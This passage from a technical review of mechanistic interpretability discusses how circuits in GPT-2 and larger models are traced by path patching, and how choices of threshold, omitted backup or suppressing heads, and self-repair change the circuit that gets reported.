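These sweeps found 18 heads. The team found eight more, the Backup Name Mover Heads, by disabling the three Name Mover Heads and repeating the first sweep, which brought the total to 26. (The abstract on the conference website says 28, but the paper lists 26 and later papers use that number.) With every other head replaced by its average output, the logit difference is 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance by this measure.

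This figure is for the 26 heads together with all 12 MLPs, which the team left running. They focused on heads because the task depends on moving a name from one position to another. But the model cannot do the task without its MLPs, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism. Wang and colleagues list the MLPs' role among the things they do not understand.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarises the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. This suggests that repeating the right name as well could cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference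 fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

The circuit therefore predicted a real weakness, though the authors say they could have found such examples without it. However, the three-step algorithm would discard both names in these sentences and have no answer left. The model still ranked the right name above the other in more than three quarters of cases, so it must be using something else. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization* makes the broader objection that explaining a narrow set of prompt formats gives limited insight into the full model.

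### A circuit in which the MLPs do the work

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a second circuit in GPT-2 small. They used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They measured the total probability of the two-digit years above the starting year minus the total probability of the rest. The model averaged 81.7% on this measure over 10,000 prompts.

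The corrupted prompt replaces the last two digits of the starting year with "01". The date still looks ordinary, but nearly every possible end year is now valid. If a component normally favours years above 32 when the starting year ends in 32, patching it makes it favour years above 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

Hanna and colleagues treated the 12 MLPs as nodes alongside the 144 heads. In the first sweep, the strongest direct effects on the logits came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. The MLPs at the end of the sentence have no direct access to the starting year, so some heads had to move it there. To find those heads, the researchers continued backwards from the last MLP.

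MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so to find its inputs, the researchers patched two paths from the sender at once, one through MLP 10 directly to the logits and one through MLP 10 and then MLP 11 to the logits. Patching only the first path would have missed part of the sender's influence. They then repeated this for MLPs 9 and 8. MLP 9 depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The resulting circuit had seven heads and four MLPs.

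Many of the heads also had a direct effect on the logits, though a weaker one than the MLPs, and the researchers chose to include those edges. They ended the main circuit at the heads rather than tracing it back to the input tokens, because they considered the MLPs the most interesting part. Their appendix includes a version that goes back to the tokens.

Path patching then helped separate the roles of the MLPs. The table gives the drop in performance from corrupting only one kind of path.

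| MLP | Direct path to the logits | Paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last component, so it can only affect the model's output directly. To see what each component contributes, Hanna and colleagues converted its output into scores for the possible years. The heads attend to the starting year and strongly raise that year's score, which suggests they only carry it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above it, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of those years. MLP 8 shows no such pattern, which fits its mainly indirect effect.

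They also applied path patching to the 3,072 individual neurons of MLP 10. Most had almost no effect. None of the most important neurons could do the comparison alone, but the combined output of the top ten was a rough version of it.

To test the whole circuit, they gave the model the original prompt only along the circuit's edges and the "01" prompt everywhere else. The score was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original performance. When they swapped the prompts, so that only the circuit received the "01" prompt, the score dropped to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task and nearly sufficient. It doesn't reproduce the model's behavior exactly, since the jump in probability from the year just below the starting year to the year just above it was 8% in the circuit and 6% in the full model.

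The circuit also worked on some other prompts. On sentences where something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, and Hanna and colleagues had to add another MLP and two heads to reach 90.3%. They also found that some sentences activate the circuit when it should stay inactive. If a sentence gives the year something ended and leaves the start year to be predicted, the model still predicts a later year, using the same circuit.

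If they had searched only for heads, as Wang and colleagues did, they would have found the components that carry the year but not the ones that do the comparison. The performance test might not have exposed the gap, because MLPs that are not nodes keep running. The choice of what counts as a node can therefore also remove the main part of the explanation before any patching begins.

### The same heads in two tasks

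In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a circuit found on one task explains anything about another. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small performed poorly on their second task. As in the original study, they patched only the heads and let the MLPs recompute.

When the indirect-object trace was repeated on GPT-2 medium with 1,000 prompts, the same kinds of heads appeared in the same order. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Mover Heads lower the right name's score, but in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model. This head had the largest effect of any on the logit difference. A circuit can therefore keep its general structure in a larger model while one type of head changes its role.

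The second task, Colored Objects, gives a solved example, then describes three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The corrupted prompts differed only in which object the question asked about.

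The trace again went from the logits to the queries of the heads found there, and then to the values of the next group. The first sweep again found heads that copy a word from the prompt. Two of them, 15.14 and 16.15, contributed 28% and 13% of the logit difference. Patching into their queries led to what Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads, which attend to the object named in the question. These depend on duplicate token and induction heads, which detect that the object was mentioned before.

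To confirm the role of the content gatherer heads, the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the level expected from guessing among three colours. When they did the same to three other heads from those layers, accuracy averaged 49.9%.

They then compared the heads in the top 2% at each stage of the two traces. Of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one circuit, 25 (78%) belonged to both. Four were only in the indirect-object circuit (three inhibition heads and head 19.1), and the three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit.

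Circuits for other tasks can overlap much less. When Merullo and colleagues traced the greater-than task in the same model, they found a circuit of 18 components, which shared three with the indirect-object circuit and four with the Colored Objects circuit. They report these overlaps as 16.7% and 22.2% of the greater-than circuit. Dividing by all the components in either circuit, as they did for the 78%, would lower these to roughly 7% and 10%. The 78% also depends on the 2% cut-off, which they chose because it was the smallest that included the heads they had identified for the indirect-object and Colored Objects tasks.

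The same heads can behave differently in different tasks. The three inhibition heads are also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of favouring the wrong ones. Corrupting them improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Forcing these three heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

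The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so this doesn't show that the model could solve the task unaided. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and redirecting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the copying heads downstream attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore seems to work the same way in both tasks, even though the model doesn't make good use of it in the second.

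### Larger models since 2025

Researchers don't seem to have moved on to tracing circuits by hand in much larger models since 2025. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, applied path patching to GPT-2 large and to two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and they knew of no earlier work that had done so on these models. But they used a program instead of tracing the circuits by hand. It runs the sweeps, selects the heads with a statistical rule and uses them as the next receivers. Like the indirect-object studies, it treats only heads as nodes.

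The size of the program's circuits suggests why a person would struggle to trace them by hand. For the indirect-object task, the circuit had 21 heads in GPT-2 small, 193 in GPT-2 large and 121 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen circuit recovered only 61% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues examined attention patterns and ran separate experiments to explain a few groups of heads. Doing the same for a hundred or more heads would take far longer. The greater-than circuits were smaller, with 34 heads in the largest model, but they exclude the MLPs, which do the comparison in GPT-2 small.

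The automated program produces different circuits depending on its settings, and Andersen and colleagues say the researcher still has to choose between a smaller circuit and one that performs better.

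## How is the cut-off chosen, and how much does it change the circuit?

Each sweep in a trace produces one number per sender, and the researcher has to decide which numbers are large enough to keep, because path patching doesn't specify a cut-off. In the early studies, researchers chose it mostly by eye. Later researchers wrote explicit rules, which make it possible to vary the cut-off and see how the circuit changes.

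### Cutting by eye

Wang and colleagues displayed each sweep as a heat map with one square per head, coloured by how much the logit difference changed. They kept the heads whose squares stood out. For the main groups, they call the effects large or significant but give no minimum effect size for keeping a head.

This works well when a few heads have much larger effects than the rest, as in their sweep into the logits. It is less reliable for moderately important heads. The colour scale has to cover the strongest head, so one very strong head makes all the others look pale. A head that stands out in one sweep could go unnoticed in another where it has the same effect.

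The team did state a numerical cut-off for the Backup Name Mover Heads, which they found by disabling the three Name Mover Heads. This lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because heads that had previously helped only slightly became the main contributors. Some of these were S-Inhibition Heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, the team kept the eight that changed the logit difference by more than 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. Their main text instead describes the group as the eight heads with the highest influence. That is a different rule, because it fixes the number of heads rather than the minimum effect a head must have.

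The threshold also doesn't depend on what a head does. Only four of the eight Backup Name Mover Heads fit that name well, because they copy the right name much as the Name Mover Heads do. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two mostly copy "John", the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice of backup heads makes no significant difference to how the circuit behaves. That is plausible while the Name Mover Heads are working, since the backups then do little. But the choice greatly affects the circuit's reported size. Eight of its 26 heads are backups, and without them and the three "fuzzy" heads it would have 15. The list also has no natural end at 26. Variengien, a co-author of the study, has written that many paths outside the published circuit also matter, and that the team has no concise way to describe them.

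Merullo and colleagues instead kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, which is about eight of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium. This 2% is a cut-off on a head's rank, unlike the 2% for the backup heads, which is a cut-off on the size of its effect. Keeping a fixed share makes two tasks easier to compare, because larger effects alone can't make a circuit bigger. But a sweep in which two heads matter then adds as many heads to the circuit as one in which thirty do.

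### A written rule

Andersen and colleagues, whose main aim was to save computation by pruning heads before patching, took the selection out of the researcher's hands with a rule they adapted from Zhang and Nanda. For each receiver, their program collects the effects of all earlier heads and calculates their mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{SD}$. A head with effect $x$ can enter the circuit only if

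$$|x| - |\bar{x}| > K' \cdot \mathrm{SD}, \qquad K' = K + \frac{2}{\sqrt{l\,H}}$$

Here $K$ is a number the researcher sets (not a set of nodes, as in the completeness test), $l$ is the sender's layer, counted from one, and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. Andersen and colleagues tried 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for $K$. Because the rule uses the absolute value of $x$, the circuit can also include heads that work against the right answer.

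The term added to $K$ makes the test stricter for early layers. In GPT-2 small, the term is 0.58 for the first layer and 0.17 for the last, so the test is strictest for the heads that start the indirect-object circuit, such as head 0.1. Andersen and colleagues argue that scores from early layers are noisier and that a head far from the receiver should have to meet a higher standard. However, the term depends only on the sender's layer, so it is the same for a first-layer head whether the receiver is in the second layer or the twelfth.

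The rule also has a floor. If no effect in the sweep exceeds a fixed value, no head enters the circuit through that receiver. The researchers tried floors of 0.001, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02. A floor is necessary because a cut-off based on the standard deviation is only relative to the other heads. If the effects were normally distributed noise, $K = 2$ would still let in nearly 5% of them before the layer adjustment, or six or seven heads out of 144.

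Whether a head passes depends on the other heads in the sweep as well as on its own effect. If 140 heads have no effect on a receiver and four have an effect of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.016. With $K = 1.5$, the threshold is at most 0.037, even in the first layer, so all four heads pass. If one of the other heads has an effect of 1 instead, the standard deviation rises to 0.084 and the threshold to at least 0.15. The same four heads now fail, although their effects haven't changed. A strong head can therefore cause this rule to exclude weaker ones, much as it can make them hard to see on a heat map.

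### Circuits found by hand and by rule

Andersen and colleagues compared the rule with manual path patching on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object and greater-than tasks and three others. In the pronoun task, the model has to continue "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "she". In the induction task, it has to complete a name it has already seen, as in "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl". In the docstring task, it has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. To score a circuit, they set every head outside it to its corrupted value and measured the percentage of the original logit difference that remained.

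| Task | Heads, by hand | Recovery | Heads, by rule | Recovery | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 15 | 75.6% | 21 | 97.0% | 14 |
| Greater-than | 8 | 71.7% | 8 | 79.7% | 6 |
| Gendered pronouns | 7 | 80.2% | 5 | 74.7% | 4 |
| Induction | 14 | 86.3% | 22 | 93.4% | 13 |
| Docstring | 23 | 41.1% | 36 | 60.4% | 22 |

On the indirect-object, induction and docstring tasks, the rule found all but one of the heads in the manual circuits and added 7, 9 and 14 more, respectively, so the manual circuits look over-pruned. On greater-than, both circuits have eight heads but differ in two of them, and the rule's circuit scored 8 points higher. On pronouns, the manual circuit was larger and recovered more than the rule's.

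Andersen and colleagues don't state where the manual circuits came from, so it is unclear whose work this comparison tests. They cite an earlier study for each task, but the circuits published in those studies don't match the ones they tested. The docstring study, by Heimersheim and Janiak, examined a four-layer model without MLPs, so it can't have supplied 23 heads in GPT-2 small. The main greater-than circuit of Hanna and colleagues had seven heads and four MLPs, not eight heads. The indirect-object circuit had 26 heads, not 15. Removing its backup and fuzzy heads does leave 15, but the equal count doesn't show that they are the same heads. If they are, someone pruned the circuit further after its discoverers had finished, and the low score reflects that later pruning.

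The comparison also favours the rule. For each task, Andersen and colleagues ran the program with 16 combinations of $K$ and the floor, but had only one manual circuit. From the program's results, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 75% of the logit difference, or for the best compromise between size and recovery if none did. Larger circuits also tend to recover more, so it is fairer to compare circuits of similar size. On the indirect-object task, the rule's 19-head circuit recovered only 52.5%, while the 15 manual heads recovered 75.6%. On the docstring task, the rule's 14-head circuit recovered 40.2%, about as much as the manual circuit did with 23 heads. The results therefore don't show that either method is generally better at choosing heads.

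The reported figures for the rule's docstring circuit conflict. In two tables it has 46 heads and a recovery of 64.6%, in a third it has 36 heads and 60.0%, and in the comparison with manual patching it has 36 heads and 60.4%. Both sizes appear in the full results with a floor of 0.01, one for $K = 1$ and the other for $K = 1.5$, so they probably come from different settings. The conflict doesn't affect the comparison, since either circuit is larger than the manual one and recovers more.

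The pronoun result is more sensitive to the cut-off. The reported five-head circuit recovers 74.7%, just under the 75% requirement. Another setting gave nine heads and recovered 97.0%, more than the manual circuit. If Andersen and colleagues had applied their criterion strictly, the rule would have produced the larger circuit with the higher recovery on this task too.

### Moving the settings

The full results for the indirect-object task show how much the two settings affect the circuit. Each cell gives the circuit's size and its recovery.

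| Floor | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.5$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 115 heads, 113.5% | 112 heads, 112.0% | 46 heads, 110.8% | 27 heads, 106.4% |
| 0.01 | 34 heads, 112.9% | 31 heads, 110.3% | 25 heads, 104.6% | 21 heads, 97.0% |
| 0.02 | 23 heads, 94.2% | 19 heads, 52.5% | 18 heads, 41.2% | 13 heads, 27.4% |

A floor of 0.001 gave the same results as 0.002.

With the floor at 0.02, raising $K$ from 1 to 1.5 removes four heads and lowers recovery by 42 points. With the floor at 0.002, raising $K$ from 1.5 to 2 removes 66 heads but lowers recovery by only about one point. The number of heads removed is therefore a poor guide to the damage. One reason may be that every head in the circuit is also a receiver. If a head just misses the cut-off, the program never tests what feeds into that head, so it also misses any heads it would have found only that way.

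Andersen and colleagues used a floor of 0.01 and $K = 2.5$ to get the circuit they report, with 21 heads and 97.0%. Doubling the floor would have left 13 heads and 27.4%. Someone who tried only the higher floor might have concluded that path patching finds a poor circuit for this task.

Recovery exceeds 100% in 11 of the 16 combinations, which can happen when some of the discarded heads work against the right answer. A circuit at 113% is as far from the model's behaviour as one at 87%. But a requirement of "at least 75%" has no upper limit, so a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference passes just as one that matches it does.

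The cut-off affects the other tasks differently. On induction, a floor of 0.01 or 0.02 gives an eight-head circuit that recovers 49%, whatever the value of $K$. The lower floors give circuits of 22 to 107 heads that recover 87% to 95%. Presumably the later sweeps contained no effect above 0.01, so the higher floors ended the trace early. On pronouns, a larger circuit can do worse, as nine heads recover 97.0% and 103 heads recover only 79.0%.

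A setting that works for one model can fail for another. On greater-than, a floor of 0.02 barely reduces recovery in GPT-2 small. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same floor leaves eight heads and a recovery of −40%, meaning the circuit favors the wrong numbers. With a floor of 0.002 and one value of $K$, the circuit has 34 heads and a recovery of 79%. The researchers therefore had to choose the settings again for each task and model, and they did so by looking at the scores.

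An inconsistency in the GPT-2 large results makes small differences hard to trust. If the effects and the floor stay the same, raising $K$ can never add a head, because any head that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one. Yet on the indirect-object task with a floor of 0.002, the circuit grows from 193 heads at $K = 1.5$ to 385 at $K = 2$. Either the effects changed between runs, perhaps because the program drew different prompts, or the table contains an error. The paper reports the 193-head circuit as its main result for this model.

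### How much recovery to demand

Choosing the settings by their scores replaces one cut-off with another, the 75% requirement. The table below uses the same results for GPT-2 small to show how much this requirement changes the circuit. For each level of recovery, it gives the smallest circuit among the 16 combinations that reaches that level.

| Task | At least 75% | At least 85% | At least 90% | At least 95% |
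|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 heads | 21 heads | 21 heads | 21 heads |
| Greater-than | 8 heads | 28 heads | 101 heads | none |
| Gendered pronouns | 9 heads | 9 heads | 9 heads | 9 heads |
| Induction | 22 heads | 22 heads | 22 heads | none |
| Docstring | none | none | none | none |

Within this range, the level makes no difference for the indirect-object and pronoun tasks, but it greatly changes the size of the greater-than circuit. At 75%, greater-than appears to have the smallest circuit of all the tasks. At 85%, its circuit is larger than the indirect-object circuit, and at 90% it includes 70% of the model's heads. Whether the greater-than circuit is simpler than the indirect-object circuit therefore depends on the level chosen, which many readers would take for a technical detail.

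Elimadi (September 2026), in the preprint *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found the same kind of dependence when comparing two models on a single task. To test whether models that resist adversarial attacks are easier to reverse-engineer, Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens in two ways. The standard model learned to predict the next token as usual. The robust model also had to predict it after an algorithm had slightly shifted the token embeddings in the directions that most disrupted its predictions. Both models still choose the right name in over 99% of indirect-object sentences.

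Elimadi then used gradients to estimate the effect of each of the 32,491 edges and ranked the edges by the absolute size of their effects. In a circuit of size $k$, the top $k$ edges carry their clean values, and all the others carry values from a prompt in which the two names have swapped places. The score is the normalised faithfulness introduced earlier. Elimadi tested 16 sizes, from a single edge to the whole graph, and recorded the first size that reached each level of faithfulness.

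| Faithfulness demanded | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit. At 80% and 85%, the models are tied, and at 95% the robust model needs an eighth as many edges. A researcher who picked one level in advance could have reported any of these results, depending on the level.

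The robust model's advantage at high levels is better supported than the standard model's advantage at 70%. At 90% and 95%, Elimadi found the robust model ahead for all four robust models that passed the checks, and again for a pair of models trained on different text. At 70%, one of those four robust models tied with the standard one, and in the other pair the robust model needed fewer edges, 512 against 1,000. Elimadi doesn't regard anything below 85% as a circuit, and by that standard the ranking never reverses but only changes from a tie to a clear difference. But the 85% minimum is also a choice. Of the five rule-based circuits that Andersen and colleagues compared with manual ones on GPT-2 small, four recovered more than 74% but only two recovered more than 85%.

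The sizes are also approximate. Elimadi tested nothing between 512 and 1,000 edges, so a circuit reported as 1,000 edges could have a true size anywhere from 513 to 1,000, and two circuits both reported as 1,000 could differ by almost a factor of two. The study used 200 prompts and one run per model, and did not estimate how much the results would vary with other prompts.

### One point or the whole curve

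Elimadi also published the scores behind the table, which explain why the standard model's circuit grows so quickly.

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13% | −9% |
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

In the standard model, faithfulness rises steeply to 87% at 1,000 edges and then almost levels off. Reaching 91% takes 7,000 more edges, and reaching 95% takes a circuit of 16,000 edges, about half the graph. Stopping at 1,000 edges would be reasonable, but it wouldn't mean that the rest of the model hardly matters. A report that gave only "1,000 edges, 87% faithful" would leave open whether the missing 13% depends on a few hundred edges or many thousands. The researcher can probably find and explain a few hundred, but if the 13% is spread over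 thousands, there may be no compact circuit that accounts for it.

The curve also shows a problem with recording the first size that reaches a level. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but falls back to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000. The robust model's circuit would then be half the size of the standard model's, instead of one eighth.

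Such dips are possible because some edges work against the right answer, and ranking by absolute size does not distinguish them from helpful ones. The effect is strongest in very small circuits. With 32 edges, the standard model scores −108%, far worse than with every edge corrupted. A researcher who saw only this result would probably reject the ranking, although it gives 87% with 1,000 edges.

Summarising the curve in one number brings back the original difficulty. Elimadi calculated the area under each curve, with the number of edges on a logarithmic scale, and obtained 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. The standard model does better by this measure because the logarithmic scale gives a lot of weight to small circuits, where neither model works well.

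In Andersen and colleagues' indirect-object results, recovery jumps from 52.5% with 19 heads to 97.0% with 21, and exceeds 100% from 25 heads upwards. These circuits come from different settings, so the 21-head circuit need not contain all 19 heads of the smaller one. Even so, the jump suggests that a slightly stricter selection can lose a large part of the behaviour. In the greater-than results, recovery climbs slowly, from 79.7% with eight heads to 91.0% with 101. A reader who saw only one circuit, with about 80% recovery, could hardly tell whether a small change in the cut-off would change recovery a lot or a little.

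Researchers who develop automated methods already vary the cut-off routinely. For example, Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes how the developers of ACDC, a program that prunes edges automatically, evaluated it over a range of thresholds. Researchers can do the same for a circuit traced by hand with little extra work. They already have an effect size for every head tested in the sweeps, so they can add or remove heads in order of effect size and run each version on the test prompts. For the indirect-object circuit, they could start with four versions: the full 26 heads, 23 without the fuzzy heads, 18 without the backup heads, and 15 without either group.

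## How does a circuit with too few edges misrepresent the model?

A component that the model uses can score below the cut-off, and some components never get a score because the search doesn't reach them. The finished circuit's errors depend on which of these components are missing. For example, the circuit can make the model look more fragile or more confident than it is.

### Components that can replace each other

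Two heads that can do the same job both score zero when a researcher corrupts them one at a time. If the logit difference is $3 \times \max(u, v)$ and the heads' outputs $u$ and $v$ both equal 1 on the clean prompt, corrupting either head alone leaves the logit difference at 3, but corrupting both lowers it to 0.

A researcher who discarded both heads would notice, because the circuit would fail. The mistake is harder to spot if the heads are slightly unequal. If $v$ is 0.9, corrupting the first head lowers the logit difference by 0.3, and corrupting the second still has no effect. With a cut-off of 0.1, the researcher keeps the first head and discards the second. The circuit scores 3, the same as the model, but it implies that the behaviour depends entirely on the first head, even though corrupting that head in the model lowers the logit difference by only 0.3.

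Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with the Name Mover Heads. When they disabled all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the Backup Name Mover Heads took over. Even head 10.7, which normally lowers the score of the right name, now raised it. Without this experiment, they would have published a circuit in which only three heads copy the name, and readers would have expected the model to fail without them.

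Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Disabling the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' individual effects. When they disabled the Name Mover Heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond, so the backups' response accounts for part of the recovery.

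They then tested whether a researcher could have found the backup heads from the intact model. When they ranked heads by the effect of disabling each one alone, a backup head ranked above a non-backup head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they ranked heads by how much that effect grew after the Name Mover Heads were disabled, the figure rose to 94%. It was only 40% when they instead disabled other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Mover Heads in particular.

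A lower cut-off wouldn't reliably solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup component and an irrelevant one can have identical activations, gradients and individual effects in the intact model. When they do, no score based on these can separate them. Denoising can detect some interchangeable components that noising misses, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two to recover interchangeable paths that standard searches leave out.

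### Why the model compensates

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may encourage backups to form because it favors networks that still work with parts missing, but it isn't necessary. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backups they found. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, later found similar compensation in language models trained without it. When they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer partly compensated.

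Some of the compensation doesn't require a spare part. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, the rest of the model adds 1, and a suppressing head subtracts half of whatever the others add. The logit difference is $4 - 2 = 2$. If we remove the first head, the logit difference becomes $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. It falls by 1.5 instead of 3 because the suppressing head now subtracts less, even though no other head has started to copy the name.

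McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found this in the indirect-object circuit. They compared how much each head downstream of the Name Mover Heads contributed to the logit difference before and after disabling the Name Movers. The two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total increase. A circuit that includes the backup heads but leaves out the negative heads would therefore miss much of the compensation.

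Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 2 to a logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 1.5, self-repair has offset a quarter of the loss. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, though it was rarely complete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them. Only the final normalisation follows these heads, and it divides the residual stream by its overall size, so removing a large term can scale up the others. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to this rescaling and part to MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and they doubt that there is a single mechanism.

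Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed the core's value gradually and measured how much other units, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict. Within the normal range of values, the contribution of unit $r$ was close to a straight line,

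$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when its value is halfway between those for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite version. The slope $\gamma_r$ is fixed. If it is negative, the unit contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal gets weaker, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight. Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

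On this account, the counterweight already responds to the core's signal before a researcher disables the core. The ablation moves that response to another point on the same line and doesn't switch on anything new. The results fit this account well for the true-or-false task, but the claim that it is the only explanation goes too far, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position and selected units that promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

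The role of normalisation also remains open. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. Gong and colleagues identified the backup heads slightly better when they kept the normalisation fixed. Neither result contradicts the finding for last-layer heads, since both concern different components. Ahmad and colleagues also mostly reversed a signal instead of deleting it, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

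A counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0 on the clean prompt, 1 when the core's signal is neutral and 2 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who measures only the intact model sees no contribution from it and will discard it, whether it is a spare part or has been responding to the core all along.

### Many small effects

A component can have a small effect because others compensate for it, or because it is one of many that each contribute a little. If twenty edges each contribute 2% of the logit difference and the cut-off is 3%, the researcher discards all twenty and loses 40% of it. Each decision looks reasonable on its own because each edge contributes very little.

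In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) show that a simple behaviour can be spread across many of GPT-2 small's attention heads. They gave the model a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, which the model had to supply. They corrupted each head in turn, ranked the heads by effect, and disabled all but the highest-ranked ones. They had to keep 61 of the 144 heads to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter.

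If the effects were additive and none were negative, at most 33 heads could contribute 3% or more each, so a 3% cut-off would remove at least 28 of the 61.

Draye and colleagues then trained the model further so that its heads attended to as few tokens as possible while still predicting text almost as well. The new model used only 0.22% of the possible attention links between tokens, and nine heads were enough for the same test. Pruning the original model's circuit to nine heads could produce an equally simple diagram, but it would misrepresent how that model works.

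The figure of 61 comes from a single prompt, although Draye and colleagues report largely consistent results when averaging scores over many prompts. It may also be too high, because they scored each head alone. Interchangeable heads therefore ranked low, and a better selection might have reached 90% with fewer heads. The difference was smaller on other tasks, where the original models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones.

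In another test, Draye and colleagues used the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" and traced how features related to "large" raised the score of "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of this influence, compared with more than forty in the original. They warn that even the sparse circuits do not fully explain a model's behaviour.

### Heads that work against the answer

A researcher who looks only for components that support the right answer will discard those that oppose it. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference and two heads each subtract 1, giving the model a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the first three heads gives the same answer, but its logit difference is 6, or 150% of the model's, so it overstates the model's confidence.

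Wang and colleagues kept the two Negative Name Mover Heads in their circuit. A table in their appendix shows that without these heads, the circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the full model. The circuit then makes the right name about 59 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times for the full model.

Removing only one of the two heads has less effect, giving a logit difference of 3.13 without head 11.10 and 3.27 without head 10.7. The exact size of these increases is unclear because the table gives 2.62 for the complete circuit, while the main text implies 3.10. With either baseline, removing both heads raises the logit difference by more than the sum of the two separate increases. A researcher who tested each head alone would therefore underestimate how much the two together lower the logit difference.

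Suppression also occurs in other components and on other tasks. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. A circuit without such components will misrepresent the model's confidence. It will also react more strongly to an ablation than the model does, because these components soften the effect of damage elsewhere, as the example with the suppressing head showed.

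### Components the search never reaches

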